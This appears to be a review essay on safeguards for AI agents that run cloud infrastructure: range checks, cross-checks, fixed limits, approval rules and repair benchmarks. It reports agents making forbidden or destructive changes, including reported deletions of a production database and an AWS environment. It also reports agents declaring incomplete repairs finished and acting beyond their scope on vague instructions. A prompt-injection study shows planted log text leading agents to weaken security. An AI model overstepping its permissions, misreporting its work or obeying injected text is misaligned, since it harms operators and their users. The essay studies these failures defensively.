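In normal use, the agent improved performance by up to 41% over the 1.5 GHz setting. Running permanently at 2.3 GHz was faster than the agent on programs that needed the processor, although the paper's summary could be read as claiming the 41% gain over permanent overclocking. On a program that alternated between computing and idling, permanent overclocking was 13% faster than the agent and used twice as much power.

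Wang and colleagues then injected failures, with and without the relevant check:

| Injected failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible values | performance 17% lower | no loss |
| The model always picks the highest speed, on a program limited by its disk | power 268% higher | power 18% higher |
| The model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | power 36% higher | power 3% higher |

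Part of the remaining 18% probably comes from the ten-second average, which lets a broken model hold the speed at 2.3 GHz for some time before SOL overrides it. The same broken model did no harm to a busy data store, which benefits from a high speed anyway. An operator who saw only the data store's results would have thought the model was fine until the workload changed.

One of two other agents built with SOL lends a virtual machine's idle cores to another virtual machine and has to return them before the owner needs them. If the owner is using all eight of its cores, the usage reading is accurate, but its real demand could be eight cores or 12. A model that learns from such readings underestimates demand, and in the experiments this raised the owner's 99th-percentile latency by as much as 40%. Discarding those readings kept the increase well below 10%.

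The other agent moves rarely used data to slower memory while trying to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to confuse it, the agent met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with them. When the model stayed inaccurate for a while, the check on actual effect alone took several minutes to fix the problem. Adding the accuracy check prevented the problem by keeping the bad recommendations from reaching the actuator.

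These are good results, but the experiments tested only failures that the checks were designed to catch. In the overclocking test, all the false readings were out of range. The experiments also ran on a single server. If hundreds of agents overclocked their servers at the same moment, each could pass its own checks while together they overloaded a shared power supply. The overclocking agent's checks also rely on counters from the same processor. A program that runs in a tight loop while it waits completes more instructions at a higher speed, so the agent would be rewarded for speeding up the loop, and the final check would probably count the loop as work.

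### Wrong readings that look possible

A range check can't detect a wrong value that falls within the allowed range. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines every major outage over five years in the wide-area network that connects a large cloud company's data centres. A central controller chooses routes using a map of the working links and an estimate of the traffic. An error in one of these inputs was the root cause of more than a third of the outages.

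In one case, an update made the programs that build the network map stop waiting for every router to respond, so the finished map lacked roughly a third of the available capacity. The controller checked that neither the map nor any region of it was empty, and the map passed. The controller then chose the best routes for the network shown on the map, so a check on its reasoning would have found no error. But that network couldn't carry all the traffic, and the real network became congested.

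CrossCheck compares measurements that ought to agree. The number of bytes one router sends down a link should match the number the router at the other end receives, and the estimated traffic between two cities should show up in the counters of every router along the way. CrossCheck can tell a bad input, such as a wrong traffic estimate, from a faulty counter because the wrong estimate conflicts with counters along whole paths, while the faulty counter conflicts with a few neighbouring measurements.

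In simulation, it detected every case in which traffic estimates were off by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the router data missing or corrupted. It also ran for four weeks beside the real network without controlling anything, and it raised no false alarms in normal operation and caught the one bad input known to have occurred. The low false-alarm rate matters because a controller that acts every few minutes would get several false alarms a week even at a rate of one in a thousand. The evidence for detection comes mainly from the simulations, because a system with almost any detection rate could have caught a single incident.

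A cluster has similar redundancy. Before the agent in the 100-machine example releases machines that look idle, a separate program could compare their processor use with the list of scheduled jobs. The processors would be idle at 2 p.m., but the list would show an invoicing job due at 2 a.m. This check works only if the two sources are independent, because data that pass through the same faulty collector can agree and still be wrong.

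### Later work on learned controllers

Researchers have since looked for failures that developers didn't think to inject. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than it could. A search for low scores alone would mostly find broken networks where nothing works. Their system, REGUARD, therefore maximises regret:

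R(e) = J(best known method; e) − J(learned controller; e),

where e is a sequence of network conditions and J is the total reward under those conditions. For the best known method, REGUARD runs several established hand-written algorithms and takes whichever does best.

It tested three controllers, one each for video quality, congestion control and load balancing, and found conditions in which they lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. In one case, a congestion controller called Sage cut its sending rate so sharply after occasional packet losses that its throughput was 94% below that of BBR, Google's algorithm. Such a search can show that a controller performs at least this badly in some conditions, but it can't rule out worse cases.

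REGUARD then compares what the controller did with what the better algorithm did, and turns the differences into short rules. When the current measurements match a rule, REGUARD corrects the controller's action by a limited amount. Otherwise it leaves the action unchanged. The first round of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gaps, so a 50% loss would shrink to around 10%. Retraining Sage on the difficult conditions worked less well, and also made it slower on ordinary networks. The rules also helped in difficult conditions found by other search methods, which is evidence that they work beyond the cases they were derived from. However, the rules are designed to improve the controller's own reward, so a rule that pushes Sage towards BBR's behaviour might also copy some of the harm that BBR does to Cubic connections.

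Other researchers block unsafe actions before they take effect. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) adds a filter to a controller that sets prices and capacity on a shared cloud of graphics processors. Without the filter, the controller's random trials during training often let the backlog of work grow out of control. The filter reduced unsafe actions to zero and kept the backlog bounded during a burst of demand unlike anything in training. It did this partly by charging customers more during the burst. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that turns guardrails for learned policies into monitors inside the operating system's kernel.

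### Limits that hold whatever the model does

All these checks can miss something, so it helps to have limits that don't depend on judging the model correctly. Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, had a language model write programs that decide where to run 200 services across three cloud providers, and selected the best program by simulation. The chosen program runs inside fixed limits:

- A service can go only on a machine with enough reserved capacity.
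- Important ("premium") services never go on spot machines.
- At most 5% of services move in each five-minute step.
- A service stays put for at least half an hour before a move, and again after one.
- The system drops any proposal that breaks these limits, and treats a crash of the program as no proposal.

The paper gives a short proof that the main limits hold for any program, however bad. For example, the surrounding code removes spot machines from the list before the program ranks the options for a premium service, so no ranking can select one.

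Ding and Wang then removed the limits and varied how often providers took spot machines back. A violation here means that a service was down or its machine was overloaded during a five-minute step:

| Rate of interruptions | Cost and premium violations with limits | Cost and premium violations without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731, 0.17% | $219, 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691, 0.17% | $146, 0.16% |
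| 10 times normal | $1,412, 0.17% | $825, 97.68% |

Under normal conditions, removing the limits cut the cost by 70% with almost no effect on service. An operator who tested at four times the normal rate would still have thought the limits were a waste of money. At ten times the rate, premium services were down almost all the time, because they ran on machines that kept disappearing and the program moved them around without limit. These results come from a simulator with simple assumptions about downtime. The experiment also removed every limit at once, so it can't show which one mattered. Keeping premium services off spot machines probably accounts for most of the extra cost, and the cap on moves may add almost nothing.

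Limits can also allow a lot of damage. A cap of 5% of services every five minutes allows all 200 to be moved in 100 minutes. During the search, one candidate program stayed within the limits but moved services 2,052 times as it tried to empty lightly used machines, causing violations in 61% of cases.

### What the limits would cost in the 100-machine example

At 2 p.m., the company's agent proposes to release the 40 machines that look idle. Ten are spares, and the invoicing job needs the other 30 from 2 to 5 a.m.

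A minimum reserve of 40 machines would prevent this, even if the agent had no information about the invoicing job. But 30 of those machines would sit idle for 21 hours a day, and the agent could no longer save those 630 machine-hours, which are 26% of what the company pays for. The company could recover nearly all of that saving by lowering the reserve to ten during the day and raising it to 40 at 1:30 a.m., but it would then depend on the provider having 30 machines to rent at that hour.

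A cap on the rate of change costs less but gives weaker protection. If the agent can release only two machines an hour, it will have released 24 by two in the morning. The invoicing job gets the other 16, takes 5.6 hours instead of three, and finishes at about 7:40 with no spare machines left. The cap has mainly given people twelve hours to notice the problem. If 30 machines really were surplus, releasing them all would take 14 hours and use 210 machine-hours unnecessarily. The cap should be stricter for removals than for additions, since a web service that suddenly needs 30 more machines can't wait hours for them. Additions should still have a ceiling, or a faulty agent could run up a huge bill.

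Staged scope means giving the agent a small part of the system first. It would have helped when the agent cut the web service from 60 machines to 45 and almost half of all requests could become very slow. Suppose the company gives a fifth of the traffic its own 12 machines and lets the agent manage only those. The same proportional cut leaves nine machines, and only about a tenth of all requests could become very slow. If the cut turns out to be fine, a one-day trial uses 288 extra machine-hours, because the company keeps 12 of the other 48 machines when it could have released them. Staging doesn't protect the invoicing job, which isn't part of the web traffic.

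The company can also return automatically to a fixed rule, such as 60 machines for the web service, 30 for the invoices and ten empty. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a related arrangement in robotics called runtime assurance, in which an uncertified high-performance controller runs alongside a verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. The company might switch to the rule when its data are more than five minutes old or fewer than ten machines are empty. If the agent normally saves five machines and the rule applies 10% of the time, the average saving drops to 4.5 machines.

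That downside is small, but the rule may not work when the company needs it. It can't assign machines that the agent has already given back, so it depends on the reserve. It also needs a delay before the agent regains control, or the rule and the agent could keep reversing each other's changes. If a monitoring failure makes every service in a data centre return to its larger fixed allocation at once, the services may need more machines than the data centre has. A safe action is easy to define for a processor's speed, but on a cluster it depends on what other services are doing, so it can go out of date. SOL allows for this by giving default recommendations an expiry time too.

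### Telemetry that outsiders can influence

Bad data can also be deliberate. Services log part of what users send, such as the address of a requested page, so a log line can mix text from the program with text from an outsider. Outsiders can also change metrics by sending more traffic. An agent that trusts all of this data to describe the system accurately may act on something an attacker wrote.

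In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an attacker with no special access could exploit this. They used the three applications in AIOpsLab, two designs of operations agent, and the models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The planted text gave a plausible but false explanation of a fault and a repair that would weaken the system's security. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed or carried out that repair.

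The attacks had an average success rate of 90% across 180 trials, with 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate was still 82.2% when GPT-4.1 was used with Flash, a design that adds supervision of the agent's steps. A language model judged most of the results, but a manual check of 20 found no mistakes. Of three existing detectors of malicious text, two missed every attack and one caught 15%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may be harder to mislead, but that should not be assumed without a test.

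In these trials, having a person review the agent's proposal would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the agents often added accurate details about the system, such as the exact version of a program, that made the false explanation more convincing.

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, filters outside text from the agent's telemetry, whether or not the text is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield identifies which parts of the telemetry can contain such text and creates templates for them. While the agent works, the filter replaces those parts with neutral labels, such as "User#12" for a username. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link 50 errors to one user. People can still read the original logs.

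When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded. On 12 ordinary repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it. This suggests that the filter barely affects the agent's performance, though the agent failed every run of five tasks with or without the filter, so those tasks couldn't show a decline. The tasks also involved faults, such as a wrong port number, that an agent could diagnose without users' text. If a service crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the filter would hide that clue from the agent.

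The repeated attacks weren't redesigned to get around the filter, and it has several known gaps:

- It protects only the fields that the set-up found. A new release can add log lines that no template covers, so operators would need to repeat the set-up whenever the software changes.
- Some telemetry has no regular structure for a template to match.
- The agent may read other things that an attacker can alter, such as documentation.
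- If an attacker has compromised one of the agent's tools, false information can arrive without passing through the telemetry at all.

AIOpsShield has another gap on shared infrastructure. It treats text that comes from the application itself as trustworthy and removes only what the application's users supplied. On a cluster with several tenants, a tenant may have written the whole application and could put anything in its log. The filter also leaves numbers unchanged, so a flood of fake requests would still look like real demand, and an agent might rent more machines to serve it.

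Fixed limits still apply when bad data misleads the agent, because they don't depend on its judgment. A cap on added capacity limits the bill from fake traffic. If the agent can install only software on the company's approved list, a misleading log can't cause it to install anything else. The agent could still make a harmful change within its limits, such as repeatedly restarting a healthy service.

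## How often do present agents repair systems without doing damage?

An operator's need for these safeguards depends partly on how often agents cause damage while making repairs. Several benchmarks from 2026 provide evidence about this, though their designers mostly wanted to measure whether agents can repair things at all. The most relevant benchmark fails an agent for unsafe changes as well as for poor repairs, and the best result on it is between 60% and 65%. But the agents in that benchmark had narrow permissions, and the final observation lasted three minutes.

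### Repairs without a check for side effects

Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model, all from early 2026, on SREGym's 90 problems. Without added noise, the results were:

| Agent and model | Repaired the fault | Diagnosed it correctly | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 72.6% | 60.7% |
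| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

In SREGym, a repair counts if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The benchmark's published description includes no check on what else the agent changed, and Fu and colleagues, who compared a dozen benchmark designs, also list it as having none. Some repairs in the first column may therefore have done damage, and the results can't show how many.

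STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired a fault it had misdiagnosed in about 24% of runs, or 30% of its successes. Across all the combinations, with and without noise, agents repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs they misdiagnosed. Retrying explains some of these successes. In others, the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. These were real repairs, since SREGym checks the fault itself. But an agent with a wrong diagnosis will probably change some things that weren't broken, and those changes don't affect the score unless they make the system unhealthy.

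The agents did much worse on the 13 problems that involved kinds of failure missing from earlier benchmarks. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new ones, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. In one problem, a machine's disk returned occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. On a real service, rewriting the error handling might hide the symptoms of a failing disk until the disk lost data.

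### When unsafe changes count

Incident-Arena's safety gate makes its pass rate a better guide to safe repair. Fu and colleagues tested ten models on the 20 tasks at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best pass rate is 64.3% in their abstract and 65% in their conclusion, which attributes it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort. A chart of individual tasks gives 60% for the same setting. Each setting had 60 trials, so the difference between 60% and 65% is three trials.

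Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, and the other eight models passed between 25.6% and 44.0%. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%. An operator would also want an agent to succeed every time the same fault comes back. Based on its pass rate on each task, GPT-6 Astra would repair the same fault correctly five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

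Fu and colleagues put each failed run into the first category that fits, starting with runs in which the agent never said it had finished. Their percentages for each model give roughly these totals:

| Type of failure | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair | The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 517 |
| Incomplete repair | The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 466 |
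| Incomplete repair | The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 170 |
| Unsafe repair | The agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit | 427 |
| No verdict | The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |
| Other | Mostly failed health or integrity checks | 51 |

About 59% of the failures were incomplete repairs and 22% were unsafe repairs. These shares are approximate because the breakdown covers 1,948 failures, while the pass rates imply 1,861.

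Agents made a forbidden change in 448 runs, or about 15% of all trials, including runs in which they also ran out of time. Fu and colleagues have details for 439 of these runs. In 261, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault. In 70, it changed a neighbouring setting in the right part, and in 57 it pushed the correct setting beyond its permitted range. The other 51 involved protected settings on the database server. The benchmark fails a run for crossing these limits whether or not the change hurt anyone, so the 15% figure probably overstates the damage to users.

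Incomplete repairs can also do harm, mainly because the agents tended to report them as finished. On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, agents carried out only part of the known fix in 595 runs, and declared 549 of those repairs complete. An engineer at a company would have no hidden list of faults to check against, and might close the incident before the repair was finished.

Agents often failed even after finding the fix. In 1,638 runs, the agent took every action in the designers' own solution, but 672 of those runs failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered, for example because a backlog was still draining or duplicate records remained. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check. In 145 runs, the agent had moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time. In 38, it had corrected the size of a database connection pool and then raised it past the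 limit.

Agents that declared success within two minutes of completing the fix passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test their repair under load and otherwise leave it alone. When they compared runs of the same task, the quicker agents did better on 11 of 12 tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't explain the pattern. But an agent may well keep working because it can see that something is still wrong, in which case the run would have failed even if the agent had stopped earlier.

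Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run more than doubled. The gain in pass rate is within the margin of error.

The only human baseline in this group of results comes from DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of database repair. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of its scenarios, and the best automated system in 17.9%. With 106 scenarios, that would be 99 safe repairs against 19. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold for newer models or other kinds of infrastructure. In their summary, Fu and colleagues don't name the automated system or describe the conditions the administrators worked under.

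### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan et al., 2026) isolates the step between finding a fault and fixing it. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from a test version of an online shop. A model reads the logs, metrics and system state, names the faulty service and the type of fault, then proposes an operation and its target. The proposal counts as valid if it is on that incident's list of workable plans. For example, when the cart service can't look up another service's address, the valid plan is to repair the address lookup. Restarting the cart service isn't valid because the bad lookup rule would still be there.

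The strongest models, which also retrieved reference material for each incident, named the right service 91.4% to 99.7% of the time, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when they got both the service and the type of fault right, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid. When models without retrieval got both right, 59.1% to 75.3% of their plans were invalid.

Invalid plans can be harmless or harmful, but R2Act treats them all the same. A needless restart may interrupt a service for a few seconds, while returning the service to an old version could bring back a security hole. R2Act might also reject a workable plan because it is missing from the list. Qi and colleagues tried one model's plans on a live system, and 146 of the 302 were both valid and successful. That matches the model's 48.3% validity rate, so apparently every valid plan worked. But they seem to have run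 only the valid plans, so the test can't show how many of the others would have worked or what damage they would have done.

Qi and colleagues also used a fixed table to convert each correct diagnosis into a standard action. The table produced valid plans 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best language model. A diagnosis like "routing fault in the payment service" evidently leaves out details the repair depends on, such as which routing rule to reverse. An operator who approves an agent's repair because its diagnosis looks right could therefore approve the wrong repair fairly often.

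### Vague instructions

The agents in these tests have a fault to find, but engineers also give agents routine jobs, often in a hurried sentence. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of unclear instructions. It cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

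The UnderSpecBench benchmark has 69 tasks, such as restarting a development service or silencing a known alert. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the target is on a contained system or a shared one. The system itself stays the same across versions. A program grades each run by comparing the system before and after. The run fails if the agent touched the wrong object or did more than necessary, so the grade depends mainly on side effects.

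Ji and colleagues found that agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Agents often stopped or asked a question instead of acting, and among the runs in which they acted, the rate was 55.8% to 67.8%. The abstract reports the higher range simply as a share of runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat it that way. An agent using DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate of any agent among runs in which it acted but the highest overall, because it acted 83% of the time and almost never asked for clarification. The overall rate is the better guide to how often a vague request leads to an unwanted change, while the rate among runs in which the agent acted is more useful to an engineer who already knows that the agent has changed something.

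How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, agents changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Signs of danger had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production ones.

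Agents also exceeded their scope most often in the areas closest to shared infrastructure. They did so in 59.8% of runs involving deployment and traffic and 77.2% of runs involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, but in at most 37.6% of runs in any other area. The 77.2% figure is less certain because the paper lists seven tasks in that area in one place and only three in another. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a change to a routing rule or an alert setting can affect every service that uses it, while deleting one branch of a code repository affects that branch.

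These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because only one in 32 instructions was fully specified, nobody had to approve the agents' commands, and the benchmark imitated Kubernetes instead of running it. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, two of them small, and stronger models may ask questions more often. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

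### Damage that builds up

Most of these benchmarks begin each task with a fresh system, so an agent's mistakes don't carry over to the next task. The exception is SRE-Marathon, in which about 60 faults arrive one after another on the same live application. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. One was a fixed runbook that matches alerts to scripted actions, and the others used Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run.

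For each fault, a method earns a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for also locating the cause, and the last third for also repairing it. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, for a method that groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the language model once per turn. The runbook, which uses no language model, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, so nearly all the points came from diagnosis.

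Unintended harm has little effect on this score. An attempt at a forbidden operation, such as deleting the application's namespace, would halve it, but no method tried one. Changes outside the services affected by a fault don't lower it, though they made up as much as 34.9% of one method's changes. Harm to users appears only in the separate figure for service degradation. In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, users fared worse than if nobody had intervened.

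A method could score higher and still do more harm to users. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one method scored 8.2 and reduced bad requests by 6.5%. With Kimi K2.5, it scored 23.5 but increased bad requests by about 50%. Just 1.5% of its changes with Kimi K2.5 were outside the affected services, which suggests that it did most of its damage to services it was trying to repair. Limiting which services an agent may change would not have prevented that damage.

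The method that helped users most cut bad requests by 22.6% but completed no repairs. Some of its actions may have helped for a few minutes without removing the fault. Each figure averages only three runs, one per application, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The results are weaker evidence about accumulated damage than the design might suggest. In one run, Claude Code made two configuration changes that didn't help and attempted a third, which the benchmark blocked, before it found the right repair. An agent that works like this for an hour could leave behind dozens of unnecessary settings, which might make later faults worse. But the figure for user harm covers the whole run and doesn't separate the effects of old changes from those of current faults.

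The benchmark could probably measure this with little extra work. Each run ends with 30 minutes in which no new faults begin, and the last fault should be gone about 12 minutes into that period. If users still had more trouble after that than in the run without an agent, the likely cause would be changes the agent had left in place.

Tian and colleagues also ran one agent on shorter schedules. It handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full marathon. This fits the idea that performance declines as problems accumulate, but the short runs also used different machines, timings and faults. Even if the decline is real, it could come from the number of simultaneous faults rather than damage left by earlier repairs.

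### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to line these numbers up and conclude that agents are good at SREGym, fair at Incident-Arena and hopeless at SRE-Marathon. But the benchmarks differ in what the agent may do and in what they count as success:

| Benchmark | What the agent can do | What counts as success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Run any Kubernetes command | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Not scored separately |
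| Incident-Arena | Use narrow access that varies by task | The service recovers, the repair lasts and nothing forbidden has changed | Fail the run |
| R2Act | Propose one of seven operations and a target | The plan is on the list of valid ones | Not measured |
| UnderSpecBench | Act freely inside a container | The agent makes the intended change and no other | Fail the run |
| SRE-Marathon | Use 19 tools behind a policy filter | Partial credit for grouping, locating and repairing | Reported separately, apart from forbidden operations |

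Kimi K2.5's repair rate depended heavily on the test conditions. In STRATUS, it repaired 40.4% of SREGym's faults, but no method that used it on SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.3%. SREGym gives the agent half an hour for one problem. Average repair times there ranged from about six to 22 minutes, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. SRE-Marathon's faults overlap and disappear much sooner, so many repairs that pass on SREGym would come too late.

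An agent's score can depend heavily on how success is defined. Approximate counts in Fu and colleagues' table of verdicts show that about 71% of Incident-Arena runs restored the service, but only about 38% also passed the safety gate. SREGym's measure is closer to restoration alone, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 78.5% on SREGym is not evidence that it is better than GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 60% on Incident-Arena. A fair comparison would test both models on the same tasks with the same permissions.

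The kinds of fault differ too. R2Act's faults come from a chaos engineering tool, SREGym mostly plants defects in settings and code, and more than half of Incident-Arena's tasks use a single chat application. A model may be good at repairing one kind of fault and poor at another, but readers couldn't tell which kind it is good at from a difference in its scores.

### What none of them measures

All these benchmarks score an agent on one application or one task, and none measures how the agent's repair affects other tenants on the same machines. SREGym simulates noisy neighbours, but only as a distraction for the agent. R2Act counts a higher memory limit as the correct response to a service short of memory. On a full machine, that memory may come from another tenant's service, and R2Act would still count the plan as valid.

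The tests also end too soon to detect most late harms. Even a full SRE-Marathon run, which is much longer than Incident-Arena's soak period, is meant to last only 90 minutes.

The repair benchmarks also don't adequately test whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, only ORCA-bench fully tests this, with 195 cases in which nothing is wrong, but its agents only write a diagnosis and can't change anything. An agent that responds to every false alarm with a restart or a new setting could score well on all the repair benchmarks and still cause a lot of trouble.

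Most of the tasks also start with something broken, while many of the agents in earlier sections try to make a working system faster or cheaper. Tuning a working system is arguably riskier, because there is more to lose when a service is healthy and the pressure to give up spare capacity is constant. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer database benchmark based partly on companies' real diagnosis records, includes performance tuning as an optional task alongside repair. It reports "persistent performance limitations" in the agents tested, but testing a database on its own can't show how tuning affects other services on the same hardware.

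## How much should an agent be allowed to change without approval?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS engineers had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon launched that July. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the engineers let Kiro make changes without a second person's approval, and that it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives both this account and Amazon's reply.

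Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also says the interruption was brief and that no customer contacted the company about it.

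Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region, that an AI tool was involved and that someone had more access than they should have. In its published statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee counted it as a production outage, but Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS.

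No public evidence shows that Kiro was gaming a metric. The published accounts don't mention any score it was trying to raise. The incident matters here because of the agent's permissions.

User error and a bad decision by the agent may both have contributed. The permissions made the deletion possible, but if the newspaper's account is right, Kiro still chose it. In *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), The Verge accepts that any tool could have caused the problem, but doubts that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system to make a change except in dire circumstances. Excess permissions are more dangerous when their holder is more likely to take drastic action. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

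Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and added staff training. The Verge reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which an error had made too broad.

### The case for and against asking

Chen and colleagues built STRATUS to work without human approval. They argue that a large cluster has hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures, and that engineers can hardly keep up if they must choose every response. They enforce limits instead, so STRATUS rejects any action it has no way to undo. The problem is probably smaller than the failure counts suggest, since Kubernetes already replaces failed containers automatically. But if an agent proposes a change every five minutes and each proposal takes ten minutes to review, a day's 288 proposals would take 48 hours to review.

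One argument for requiring approval for every change is that engineers may know things telemetry leaves out, such as that the finance team is closing its books tonight or that another team is halfway through moving a database. Agents are also poor judges of when to ask. In UnderSpecBench, they were almost as likely to act on a shared or production system as on a contained one. Requiring approval for every change also means that nobody has to work out in advance which ones are dangerous.

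Others would vary the agent's authority according to how reversible a change is, how much it affects and how well the agent has done before. A rough calculation supports this. Let p be the chance that a proposal is harmful, H the harm it would do, d the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer catches, t the time spent waiting for approval and c the cost of each minute's wait. Approval is then worthwhile if

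p × d × H > c × t.

Suppose a service that normally handles 100 requests a second is completely down, and the agent proposes a repair. If the agent waits ten minutes for approval, the service loses another 60,000 requests. If one proposal in ten is harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, approval is worthwhile only if a harmful proposal would lose more than 1.2 million requests, equivalent to another 200 minutes of total outage. Restarting one container is very unlikely to lose that many, but deleting a database could easily lose more.

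If the agent instead proposes to release 40 idle machines to save money, a ten-minute wait for approval uses less than seven machine-hours. Requiring approval is therefore much easier to justify for cost-cutting than for emergency repairs.

Reversibility and scope affect H, and the agent's record is evidence about p. This is a good argument for varying an agent's authority, but the formula omits the reviewer's time and any good proposals the reviewer rejects. It also requires estimating H before the change, which is difficult when the harm may fall on another tenant. Reversibility can be hard to judge too, because a released machine can't be rented back if the provider has none left.

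### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose the agent in the 100-machine example proposes to release 40 machines at two in the afternoon. A reviewer looking at the same dashboard sees 40 idle machines and a healthy web service, and will probably approve, leaving the invoicing job with nowhere to run.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all use the same dashboard. Say half of the agent's harmful proposals do damage that the dashboard doesn't show, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the rest. One reviewer then stops 40% of the harmful proposals. A second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises this to 48%, and adding more can't raise it above 50%. If a list of scheduled jobs revealed the damage in half of the hidden cases, a single reviewer would stop 60%.

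Some experiments described earlier support this. When Incident-Arena's agents reported success because a single test write had gone through, a person who saw only that test would have had little reason to object. Zheng and colleagues also found that a monitor that read only the agent's record was far less accurate than their system, which had evidence from the test infrastructure. The monitor and the system were both software, so the gap may be different for people, but human reviewers probably also need evidence from outside the agent's account.

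At Amazon's retail business, an error got through even though a person was in the loop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit the shopping site in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in it an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company hasn't said how carefully the engineer checked the advice, and one case can't show how often this happens. Amazon also says its systems let the error affect more than it should have, which is a reason to limit the scope of changes even when a person makes them.

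Amazon's approval rules on the retail side are less clear. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies requiring this. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That could mean many kinds of extra checks, so it doesn't show whether Amazon requires senior sign-off.

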